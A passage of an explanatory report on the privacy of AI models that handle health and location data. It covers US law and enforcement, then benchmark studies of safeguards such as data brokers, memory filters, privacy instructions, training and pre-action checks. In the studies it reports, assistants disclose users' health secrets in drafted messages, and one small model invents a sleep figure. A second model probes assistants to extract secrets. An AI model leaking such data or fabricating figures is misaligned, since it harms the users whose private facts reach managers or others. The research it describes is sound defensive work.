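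The Californian law also covers employees. From 1 January 2027, its rules on automated decisions will require businesses to tell people before using software to make significant decisions about them, including on hiring, pay and work assignments. People will be able to ask how the software reached its result and, with exceptions, opt out.

These rules apply only if the software replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. They apply if Ana's manager merely approves whatever staff ranking the software produces, but not if he understands the ranking, weighs it against other information and has the authority to change it.

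California's Confidentiality of Medical Information Act treats some businesses as healthcare providers if they offer consumers software designed to hold medical information. The law could apply to an assistant that imports hospital records, so those records may still have medical-privacy protection in California even when HIPAA no longer covers them.

### Lawsuits and enforcement since 2025

The main recent cases about health and location data have mostly relied on consumer protection, state privacy or eavesdropping law.

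| Case | Data | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Flo users against Meta and others, California | Answers about periods and pregnancy in the Flo app | Jury found Meta liable in August 2025; Google and Flo had agreed to pay $48 million and $8 million |
| California against Healthline | Titles of articles that suggested a reader's diagnosis | $1.55 million settlement, July 2025 |
| California against Datamasters | Lists of people with conditions such as Alzheimer's disease | $45,000 fine and a ban on selling Californians' data, January 2026 |
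| Texas against Google | Location, browsing and biometric data | $1.375 billion settlement, May 2025 |
| FTC against General Motors | Drivers' locations and driving behaviour | Order made final in January 2026, with a five-year ban on giving the data to consumer reporting agencies |

The Flo case is closest to Ana's. Users told the app about their periods and pregnancies, and Meta's software for app developers sent some of this information to Meta. In a private lawsuit, the jury found that Meta had violated a 1967 California eavesdropping law. The FTC had settled with Flo in 2021 without a fine, so the money came from the private lawsuit.

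None of these cases involved an AI assistant. In the Flo case, the users had not asked Meta's software to read their answers. Someone who connects an assistant to her medical records has asked it to read them, which could make an eavesdropping claim against its provider much harder.

### Selling someone's visits to a clinic

Location data can reach brokers through apps, advertising auctions and other brokers. In January 2024, the FTC announced its first ban on a broker's use and sale of sensitive location data. The ban applied to X-Mode Social and its successor, Outlogic. The FTC alleged that the company had helped a client target people who had visited certain specialist doctors in the Columbus, Ohio, area.

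In January 2025 the FTC finalised similar orders against Mobilewalla and Gravy Analytics. According to the FTC's complaint against Mobilewalla, the company compiled groups of people for advertisers, including pregnant women. The orders cover visits to places such as medical facilities, religious organisations and shelters. If Ana's phone appeared at an antenatal clinic, these companies could not sell data about that visit in an ordinary advertising product.

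Such orders bind only the companies they name. They also depend on lists of sensitive places, so a broker that left a small clinic off its list could still sell data about visits there. Gravy's order has exceptions for national security and law enforcement, and Gravy's subsidiary Venntel had sold location data to government agencies. Two broader measures help somewhat. Since April 2025, a Justice Department rule has restricted sales of bulk health and location data to buyers linked to China, Russia and four other countries. Since August 2026, registered brokers have had to process deletion requests that Californians submit through a single state website.

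### When police want a location history

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches by the government. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police conduct a search when they obtain seven days of a phone's location records from a mobile network, so they generally need a warrant. The Court did not decide whether obtaining records for a shorter period is also a search.

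The Supreme Court decided *Chatrie v. United States* on 29 June 2026. The case concerned a 2019 credit union robbery in Virginia. Police had no suspect, so they obtained a geofence warrant requiring Google to search for phones within 150 metres of the building. Google first supplied anonymous locations covering an hour. The police then chose a smaller group of phones and received two hours of their movements, including those outside that radius. Finally, Google gave the police three names, including Okello Chatrie's.

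The government argued that two hours of location data were too little to reveal much, since a single stop at a doctor's office does not show why someone went there. The Supreme Court rejected this argument 6–3, reasoning that even a short record can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or an abortion clinic, and that police can choose the revealing hours from a complete history. Google's Location History typically logged a phone's location 720 times a day, to within about 20 metres, while the network records in *Carpenter* averaged 101 entries a day and placed a phone within an area of at least an eighth of a square mile.

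The government also argued that Chatrie had given up his privacy by sharing the data with Google. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, rejected that argument too, because people do not lose their protection by using ordinary phone services. She likened the location history to emails, photographs and calendars, which people regard as their own even when a company stores them. This reasoning would probably help Ana if police wanted her location from an assistant's memory, though the Court has not ruled on assistants.

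*Chatrie* does not ban geofence warrants. The Court sent the case back to an appeals court to decide whether this warrant was specific enough and had probable cause at each step. The Court did not decide whether police may buy similar data from a broker. It is also uncertain how the ruling applies to a city's fare records, because they show where a rider tapped, not a phone's every movement.

For Google users, a technical change may matter as much as the ruling. In July 2025, Google moved Location History from its servers to users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. It had received 982 geofence warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

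### Federal bills and attempts to override the states

Senator Bill Cassidy introduced the Health Information Privacy Reform Act in November 2025 to close a gap in HIPAA's coverage by including technologies such as wearables and health apps. A Senate committee approved an amended version by 22 votes to 0 on 30 July 2026, according to Alston & Bird (2026). HHS would write the detailed rules, so the bill alone would not determine what an assistant's provider could do.

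The amended text would require HHS to decide how the minimum-necessary standard applies to data that companies use to train or operate AI models. Budhraja (2026), writing for a health-data company, also reports that the committee removed a requirement for apps to tell users that HIPAA does not protect their data. That notice might have corrected a common misunderstanding among users who read it.

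The SECURE Data Act, which House Republicans introduced in April 2026, is broader. It would replace the states' consumer privacy laws with a single federal one, according to the law firm Hunton's *House Republicans Introduce Comprehensive Federal Privacy Bill*. A House subcommittee divided along party lines over the bill at a June hearing, StateScoop (2026) reported.

Separately, some federal politicians have tried to override state AI laws. In 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on such laws from a budget bill, according to the Center for American Progress. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Under the order, states with "onerous" AI laws could also lose some broadband funding.

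In April 2026, the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's AI law (Axios, *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026). Colorado replaced the law with a weaker version in May, before any court had ruled. In July, the FTC asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules would override laws like Colorado's where they conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that the FTC has no power to override state law.

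| Measure | What it would do or does | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Health Information Privacy Reform Act (S. 3097) | Extends HIPAA-style duties to companies outside HIPAA | Placed on the Senate calendar on 4 August 2026 |
| SECURE Data Act (H.R. 8413) | Replaces almost all state privacy laws | In House committee at the end of August 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Limits new state duties on AI developers in three areas | A sponsor proposed protecting stronger state laws in November 2026 |
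| Executive Order 14365 | Directs lawsuits against state AI laws | In force since December 2025 |
| FTC policy statement | Argues that federal rules override some state AI laws | Proposed in July 2026 |

Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) notes that the past year's main attempts to override state AI laws were not statutes. The state privacy laws therefore still applied at the end of November. Bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends in early January. Democrats will then control the House, but heavier AI regulation could face a presidential veto, according to Londono's commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026).

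The FRONTIER Act would affect Ana less than the SECURE Data Act. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting for AI developers. It would leave in place generally applicable state laws and state rules for companies that deploy AI, which should include most privacy laws. But a company like OpenAI both develops its models and runs the assistant, so it might argue that a state rule about its assistant is a rule for developers.

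### One federal standard or stronger state laws?

Supporters of a single national standard say that Ana's rights should not change when she crosses a state line. Only 22 states have comprehensive consumer privacy laws, so a federal law could give new rights to people in the other 28. The libertarian Reason Foundation's *The SECURE Data Act presents a uniform federal framework for digital privacy* (2026) argues that the current mix of state laws creates inconsistent duties for companies and uneven protection for consumers. At the June hearing, the head of the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce said that small businesses struggle with the differences between state laws, as reported in IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026).

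How much people would gain depends on what the federal law contains. According to *The SECURE Data Act*, by the law firm Paul Weiss, the bill would generally cover a company only if it handles the data of more than 200,000 people a year and has revenue of at least $25 million. The threshold drops to 100,000 people for companies that earn at least a quarter of their revenue from selling such data. A pregnancy app with 150,000 users that sold no data would fall outside the bill, but Washington's health-data law covers even the smallest companies. If the federal law displaced Washington's without covering the app, its users would lose protection.

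Supporters of state laws also argue that states can respond sooner to new products. Washington and California already have rules on inferred data, while Congress has repeatedly failed to pass a general privacy law. Mondaq's *Here We Go Again* identifies two recurring obstacles: whether federal law should override state law, and whether individuals should be able to sue. The article predicts that lawmakers from states with stronger laws, such as California, Connecticut and Maryland, will keep resisting a weaker national standard.

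Much of the dispute is about whether federal law should be a floor, which lets states add stronger protections, or a ceiling, which stops them. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, said that an earlier draft AI bill from the FRONTIER Act's sponsors "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Representative Lori Trahan, one of those sponsors, proposed a floor in November. Under a floor, courts might have to decide whether a state law protects people more than a quite different federal one.

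HIPAA already works as a floor. It generally overrides contrary state laws but leaves more protective ones in place, and hospitals have operated under both for more than 20 years. The rules they follow are somewhat less uniform as a result, but their experience shows that a national minimum is workable for health data. A floor would be better for Ana because it would protect her in states that have no privacy law and preserve her right to sue over her pregnancy score if she lived in Washington.

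## Which safeguards reduce exposure, and what do they cost?

Laws and company policies set out how an assistant's maker should treat Ana's data. Technical safeguards can make some leaks impossible and others less likely, whatever the terms of service allow, but many also make the assistant slower or less helpful. How much they protect her data depends on where in the process they act, because a late safeguard can stop a leak but can't undo earlier exposure.

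| Where it acts | Example | Does it limit exposure? | Does it limit leakage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before data reaches the model | The assistant receives "busy 10–11" instead of Ana's calendar entry | Yes | Yes, for whatever it holds back |
| In memory | A filter keeps health notes out of work messages | Yes, for the model that writes the message | When the filter judges correctly |
| In the model's judgement | An instruction to protect privacy | No | Partly |
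| Before an action | A check on an email before it goes out | No | Partly |

### Computing the answer before the model sees the data

Kodathala and colleagues built AskWearables, a broker that gives an AI assistant only the wearable data a question requires. For example, an assistant does not need six weeks of heart-rate readings to tell a user how she slept last night. All three authors work for Sports Vision AI, which publishes the system's code, and they wrote most of the tests as well as the broker.

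Suppose Ana asks, "Did I sleep badly?" Her assistant sends the question to a planner, a language model that receives the question and a list of available measures but never her records. The planner turns the question into a structured query, such as "compare last night's sleep with her usual sleep". A gate written in ordinary code then checks the query against the permission Ana gave this assistant, which sets the purpose, the measures, and the maximum period and level of detail. If the query passes, tested code computes the answer from her records and the assistant receives a short packet with the result and any warnings about missing data. The gate ignores any purpose stated in a request, so the assistant cannot get more information by claiming a new one.

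The packet can have four levels of detail. Suppose Ana slept for 5 hours 40 minutes last night. On the middle half of her recent nights, she slept for between 6 hours 50 minutes and 7 hours 40 minutes, a range of 50 minutes. Last night was 70 minutes below that range, or 1.4 times its width. AskWearables calls a distance of up to 0.5 times the width "slightly" below usual, up to 1.5 times "moderately" below and anything more "far" below, so Ana's night was "moderately" below usual.

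| Level | What the assistant might receive | What this reveals |
|---|---|---|
| 0: flag | "Under 6 hours: yes" | Ana had a short night |
| 1: range | "Moderately below usual" | The night was unusual for her, but not how long she slept |
| 2: values | "5 h 40 min, moderately below usual" | The exact length of her sleep |
| 3: raw data | Asleep from 23.40 to 06.10, with 50 minutes awake across three interruptions | When she goes to bed and how often she wakes, which might hint at pregnancy |

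The gate releases the lowest level that answers the query. Ana asks for a comparison, so she would get level 1 even if her permission allowed exact values. That is enough for the assistant to suggest an early night.

Kodathala and colleagues compared this design with two common ones. One puts the person's whole record in the prompt, and the other gives the assistant open tools that fetch any measure for any dates. They tested nine models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, mostly on invented people whose true sleep and step figures they knew.

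| Result | Whole record | Open tools | AskWearables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy runs with a leak | 55.0% (165 of 300) | 23.7% (71 of 300) | 0.3% (1 of 300) |
| Correct answers to the authors' own questions | 83% | 82% | 97% |
| Correct answers to answerable questions in an outside benchmark | 56% | 55% | 50% |
| Health data given to the model per question (median) | 11,630 characters | 666 characters | 934 characters |

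In one privacy test, the user asked the assistant to use sleep data to explain to a manager why a meeting had to move. When the assistant had the whole record, 41 per cent of the drafts disclosed sleep figures or other health data. The only AskWearables leak also came from this test. A small open model that had received no sleep figure made one up, writing that the user had slept "about 5 hours".

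The researchers set the permissions so that the gate withheld every item that would count as a leak. The assistants could therefore leak only by inventing a figure, so the result shows that the gate worked, not that the assistants would have withheld the data themselves. The three most advanced models leaked in at most one of 20 runs under any design, so the test found no privacy benefit for those models. Open tools also delivered slightly less data than AskWearables, but they would have let the assistant fetch much more.

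The outside benchmark, PHIA, is a published set of questions about wearable data. On PHIA's answerable questions, GPT-6.2 Astra's accuracy fell from 65 per cent with the whole record to 45 per cent with AskWearables, and Claude Fable 5.2's fell from 67 to 52 per cent. The gate often released too little data. In 191 of 1,080 runs, the answer required a number of days, but the assistant received only a yes or no. In another 108, the question was about "heart rate", but the permission covered only resting heart rate.

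Kodathala and colleagues then changed the broker so that it released counts and suggested permitted alternatives. Six open models answered 55 per cent of new questions correctly with either the revised broker or the whole record. When the researchers scored the same answers against PHIA's answer key, which defines some terms differently, the broker still trailed the whole record by 40 to 47 per cent.

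AskWearables also declines many questions that an assistant with the full data could answer, such as those about medians or sleep stages. The extra planning step raised GPT-6.2 Astra's typical response time from 3.0 to 6.5 seconds, but the shorter input cut Claude Fable 5.2's cost per correct answer from about 7.9 to 3.0 cents.

Even coarse answers can reveal sensitive information about Ana. If the assistant learned every day that her temperature was above usual, it could suspect a pregnancy without seeing the readings. Many small answers can also be combined to reconstruct the record. The gate can limit the number of answers per day, but the researchers did not test this. The planner also reads every question, so "Could my raised temperature mean I'm pregnant?" reveals Ana's suspicion before the gate acts.

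CityOS uses a similar idea for street cameras, and other systems apply it to whatever an agent reads. *Minim* (2026) describes a trusted local filter that scores each item by how much the task needs it and how sensitive it is. The filter kept only 12 per cent of the items. General language models prompted to do the same job kept slightly more of what the task needed, but they also kept sensitive material that it did not need. A much larger model was only marginally better.

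### Keeping data on the device or in sealed hardware

A provider can also limit who sees the data while the model works on it. With on-device processing, the model runs on Ana's phone, so her records need not reach the provider's servers. Phones have less memory and power than data centres, so they can run only smaller models, which may give worse answers and drain the battery.

Some designs use a small local model only to prepare data for a larger model elsewhere. *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions* (2026) describes a design that rewrites a user's request before it leaves the device. The user can choose a mode that prioritizes either privacy or usefulness. Ana might choose privacy for a question about sick pay and usefulness for a question about which medicines are safe for her.

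Confidential computing is designed to let a large model in a data centre process data without the centre's operator being able to read it. Before sending her data, Ana's phone requests a signed statement, called an attestation, that identifies the software running in a protected part of the server's processor. If the phone is set to accept that software, it encrypts her data so that only the protected part can decrypt it. The answer is also encrypted before it is sent back.

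Protected hardware could give users the kind of encryption that Christakis found missing from all five health products. Its protection depends on the chip maker and on someone outside the company checking what the approved software does. Researchers have also found ways to extract secrets from this hardware, for example by measuring its timing or tampering with its memory.

Neither on-device processing nor sealed hardware prevents an assistant from sharing information with the wrong person. Suppose an assistant that runs entirely on Ana's phone emails her manager that she has an antenatal appointment. Her manager now knows, even though no outsider has read her calendar and every connection was encrypted. Sealed hardware would not stop that email either. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of agent privacy, also says that secrecy alone does not make a flow of information appropriate.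 Both methods protect Ana from the provider, but she needs another safeguard against her assistant's mistakes.

### Filtering what memory returns

One place to catch private facts that don't belong in a message is between the assistant's memory and the model that writes the message. In *HEAMS*, Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026) tested this with benchmarks they developed for memory systems. They gave assistants stored facts about a user and 729 messages to write, and labelled which facts each message could include.

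The researchers then added a filter, which they call recall governance, to their own memory system, MilaMem. Whenever MilaMem retrieves a note, a language model checks it against a written policy that allows sensitive information through only when the task clearly needs it.

| Memory system | Forbidden facts leaked | Permitted facts included | Helpful messages | Helpful messages with no leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
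| No memory | 1.2% | 26.5% | 33.9% | 33.2% |
| Everything in the prompt | 50.8% | 96.5% | 94.7% | 29.1% |
| Mem0 | 50.2% | 84.6% | 76.7% | 22.8% |
| Letta | 45.5% | 78.3% | 76.3% | 23.2% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 53.3% | 96.1% | 94.8% | 26.8% |
| MilaMem | 35.3% | 63.1% | 74.9% | 30.9% |
| MilaMem with the filter | 16.7% | 57.5% | 70.1% | 46.0% |

MilaMem with the filter leaked 16.67 per cent of forbidden facts, compared with about 50 per cent for the ordinary systems. Part of that difference comes from MilaMem itself, which leaked less and left out more even without the filter. Adding the filter cut leaks from 35.32 to 16.67 per cent and reduced the share of helpful messages from 74.9 to 70.1 per cent. People who switched from HippoRAG 2 would lose far more helpfulness, because almost 95 per cent of its messages were helpful. Even with the filter, most messages either leaked something or were not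 helpful enough.

GPT-4o mini scored the messages, and the researchers did not compare its scores with human judgments. The filter also has to read each note to decide whether to pass it on, so it moves exposure from one model to another.

A filter can also work earlier, by preventing a fact from being stored. When Goel and colleagues set rules such as "Do not retain the user's health information", MilaMem later returned at most 15.6 per cent of the forbidden facts, but it also lost 15.5 per cent of the facts it was allowed to keep. If Ana banned health notes, her assistant might lose a nut allergy she wanted it to remember, along with some facts unrelated to health.

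Deleting a fact later was much less reliable. MilaMem carried out 47 per cent of deletion requests and Letta 19 per cent, while the other systems carried out none. The zero scores partly reflect how the researchers connected the systems, since Mem0 has a delete function that the test did not use. Even when MilaMem carried out a request, it only hid the note from searches and kept a copy in its log.

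A measure with fewer drawbacks is to sort memories under headings such as health, employment and housing, so that the model can identify which ones belong together. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* reports that this made memories from one area of life less likely to affect answers about another, lowering the rate by an average of 8.8 percentage points across seven models. The share of cases in which a model failed to use a helpful memory also fell slightly, from 23.3 to 20.7 per cent. The best version let the sorting model add new headings.

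The same study tested passing on only memories that closely resembled the request. The stricter of the reported settings cut unwanted carry-over from 56.2 to 24.4 per cent, but the models then failed to use helpful memories in 71.3 per cent of cases. Sorting interferes much less with the use of helpful memories, but it works badly for facts that belong in two categories, such as Ana's note that she needs a second bedroom because she is expecting a baby, which concerns both housing and health.

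### Asking or training the model to be discreet

The easiest safeguard is to add a sentence to the assistant's instructions telling it to protect the user's privacy. *PrivacyBench* (Mukhopadhyay, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 48 invented people whose emails, chats and purchases contained secrets they had shared with only some of their friends. A second model played an acquaintance and tried to draw out a secret in up to ten rounds of conversation, by asking directly or steering towards related subjects.

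The privacy instruction cut the average leak rate from 15.8 to 5.1 per cent of conversations. It also made the assistants more useful by reducing how often they wrongly kept secrets from people who were allowed to know them, from 35.7 to 27.8 per cent of cases. But the leak rate of one model, Kimi K2, rose from 14.6 to 18.1 per cent under direct questioning.

The instruction did not reduce exposure. The assistants' search software still retrieved documents containing the secret in about 62 per cent of turns, so protecting the secret depended on the model not revealing it. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also counted only complete disclosures, so a hint that let the acquaintance guess the secret would not have raised the leak rate.

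*PrivacyFlow*, a study by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, found less benefit from privacy instructions. Its benchmark, also called PrivacyBench, has agents carry out series of ordinary jobs with email, calendars and notes. In three models, a privacy instruction changed the share of tasks without a leak by at most 3.2 percentage points. Gemini 3.8 Flash got worse, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 became less useful without becoming more private. An instruction may help more when someone is trying to extract a secret than when a secret happens to be in a file the agent is forwarding.

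More specific instructions seem to work better. Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* describes PrivacyChecker, which makes the model list every information flow in a planned message, using the five elements of contextual integrity. The model then marks each flow "allow" or "withhold" and gives a reason. Developers can add fixed rules, such as never sharing a phone number. For an email declining Ana's meeting, the model should allow the fact that she is unavailable and withhold the scan.

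On the PrivacyLens test, PrivacyChecker reduced GPT-4o's leak rate from 33.1 to 8.3 per cent. Microsoft then tested OpenAI's o3 with working tools such as Gmail. Compared with a general privacy instruction, PrivacyChecker reduced the leak rate from 24.3 to 6.7 per cent with two tools, and from 28.6 to 16.7 per cent with three. Both models are now old, and the method depends on the model identifying every information flow that matters.

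Training could make such judgements habitual. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many messages and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. *It Takes Two* (2026), a study from the Korean university KAIST and the company DeepAuto.ai, gives the score used in one such method:

score = share of necessary facts included − share of forbidden facts included

Suppose Ana's letter to her landlord needs four facts and must leave out five others, including her pregnancy. A letter with three of the four facts and no leak scores 0.75. A letter with all four that also mentions the pregnancy scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. In this example, training would favour the letter that reveals her pregnancy, because combining completeness and privacy in a single score lets one make up for the other.

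The researchers' alternative, SelfCI, separates the two aims. The model first explains why each fact in a training example should or should not be shared. One copy of the model then receives the reasons for including facts, and another the reasons for withholding them. Training pushes the original model towards words that both copies consider likely. Its target for each next word is proportional to:

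(probability from the including copy)^λ × (probability from the withholding copy)^(1 − λ)

λ, normally 0.5, sets the balance between the two copies. Suppose the including copy gives "boiler" a probability of 0.3 and "baby" 0.1, while the withholding copy gives them 0.3 and 0.001. With λ at 0.5, the combined values are 0.3 and 0.01, so "baby" drops from a third as likely as "boiler" to a thirtieth as likely. The table shows results for one small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

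| Measure | Before privacy training | Reinforcement learning | SelfCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages with everything needed and nothing forbidden | 36.2% | 45.2% | 55.3% |
| Leak rate on PrivacyLens | 56.6% | 53.8% | 47.1% |
| Helpfulness on PrivacyLens (0 to 3) | 2.59 | 2.59 | 2.62 |

Usefulness hardly fell in this case. Microsoft found that merely telling another small model, Mistral 7B, to reason about privacy first cut its leaks from 47.9 to 28.8 per cent but lowered its helpfulness from 1.78 to 1.17. Reinforcement learning restored the helpfulness and kept most of the reduction in leaks.

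Trained models still leak often. After SelfCI, almost half of the PrivacyLens cases leaked, and the leak rate rose slightly for one of the seven models. All the main experiments used models with at most eight billion parameters, far smaller than leading assistants. They also used invented examples in which every fact already had a label, but real users disagree about those labels. Ordinary fine-tuning could later undo some of the benefit.

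### Checking a plan before the assistant acts

The last chance to prevent a leak is just before the assistant sends a message or changes a shared calendar. *PrivacyFlow* describes a system that reviews the plan at that point and tries to predict what each recipient could infer from it.

Suppose Ana asks her assistant to decline a meeting. The system rates the sensitivity of the data involved, lists what each recipient would receive and considers what they already know. If her manager remembers that she was also away four weeks ago, "I have a regular hospital appointment" could reveal more to him than to a stranger. The system compares what the plan would reveal with the purpose of the data, then decides whether to carry out the plan, block it or ask Ana. If the plan reveals too much, the system first tries leaving details out or making them vaguer.

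The researchers tested six models on 5,873 tasks arranged in 986 sequences of four to eight. The check reduced the number of tasks with a leak by 53 to 80 per cent. The table covers four of the models.

| Model | Sequences with no leak, before and after | Average usefulness, before and after (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51.6% → 81.7% | 0.85 → 0.76 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.9% → 75.1% | 0.97 → 0.94 |
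| GPT-5.4 | 38.3% → 75.3% | 0.92 → 0.77 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 14.6% → 69.8% | 0.90 → 0.72 |

Even a good check lets leaks build up. With it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 avoided a leak in 96.6 per cent of tasks. If the tasks were independent, the chance of getting through 40 of them without a leak would be:

0.966^40 ≈ 25 per cent

Everyday tasks are probably safer than these, because the researchers deliberately placed sensitive facts where an agent might pick them up.

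The check often made the agent less useful without preventing a leak. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, it caused 240 new task failures, and in 201 of them the agent had leaked nothing even without the check. Usually the plan had left out a detail the task needed, so better planning might recover much of the lost usefulness without causing more leaks.

The assistant can ask the user when it is unsure, but models differ widely in how often they do. Gemini 3.8 Flash asked in 3.1 per cent of tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 25.3 per cent and GPT-5.4 in 89.4 per cent. If every disclosure the user approved counted as acceptable, 98.2 per cent of GPT-5.4's sequences would have been both private and reasonably useful, up from 69.9 per cent. But a language model played the user and accepted nearly every plan. A person asked about nine tasks in ten may start approving plans without reading them, and may save little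 effort by using the assistant.

The check also made Gemini 3.8 Flash take 3.9 times as long and process 2.9 times as much text. The agent that carries out the approved plan receives a list of the data it may share, but no code stops it from sharing something else. The "rule of 2" leads to firmer controls, since an organisation can build an assistant that cannot send anything without a person's approval.

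### Combining safeguards

No single safeguard covers everything, so an assistant will probably need several. Suppose an assistant used both the HEAMS filter, which roughly halved leaks, and a check that removed 53 to 80 per cent of what remained. If the two safeguards' errors were unrelated, about 9 to 22 per cent of the original leaks would get through.

The two safeguards probably make related mistakes because both rely on language models. A model that fails to flag "a second bedroom by July" when it filters memory may also fail to flag the phrase in the finished letter. None of these studies tested the two safeguards together. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* tested a different combination, sorted memory with privacy instructions, and found a consistent but small further reduction.

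Limits written in code fail differently from a model's judgement, which makes them a better complement to it. A calendar tool that returns only busy hours cannot reveal the scan, whatever the model does. Such a tool works well for predictable requests, such as finding a free evening. It is much harder to write one for "update my landlord on my situation", where somebody still has to judge which facts are relevant.

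How much a safeguard reduces an assistant's usefulness also depends on what the designer sets first. *Agents That Know Too Much* describes a "utility-first" approach, in which the user or designer states how good the answer must be and the system then reveals the least data that achieves it. To plan Ana's dinners, the assistant needs only her free hours, and to answer her question about sleep, it needs only a comparison with her usual nights. Hiding the rest of her data would make these answers almost no worse. But to tell her whether a painkiller is safe, the assistant needs to know that she is pregnant, and a safeguard that hid this could harm her.

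The strictest settings should therefore apply to messages to people who could use the information against her. If her assistant is too vague with her manager, he may have to ask again what times she is free, but it may leave out a symptom that matters if it is too vague with her midwife.
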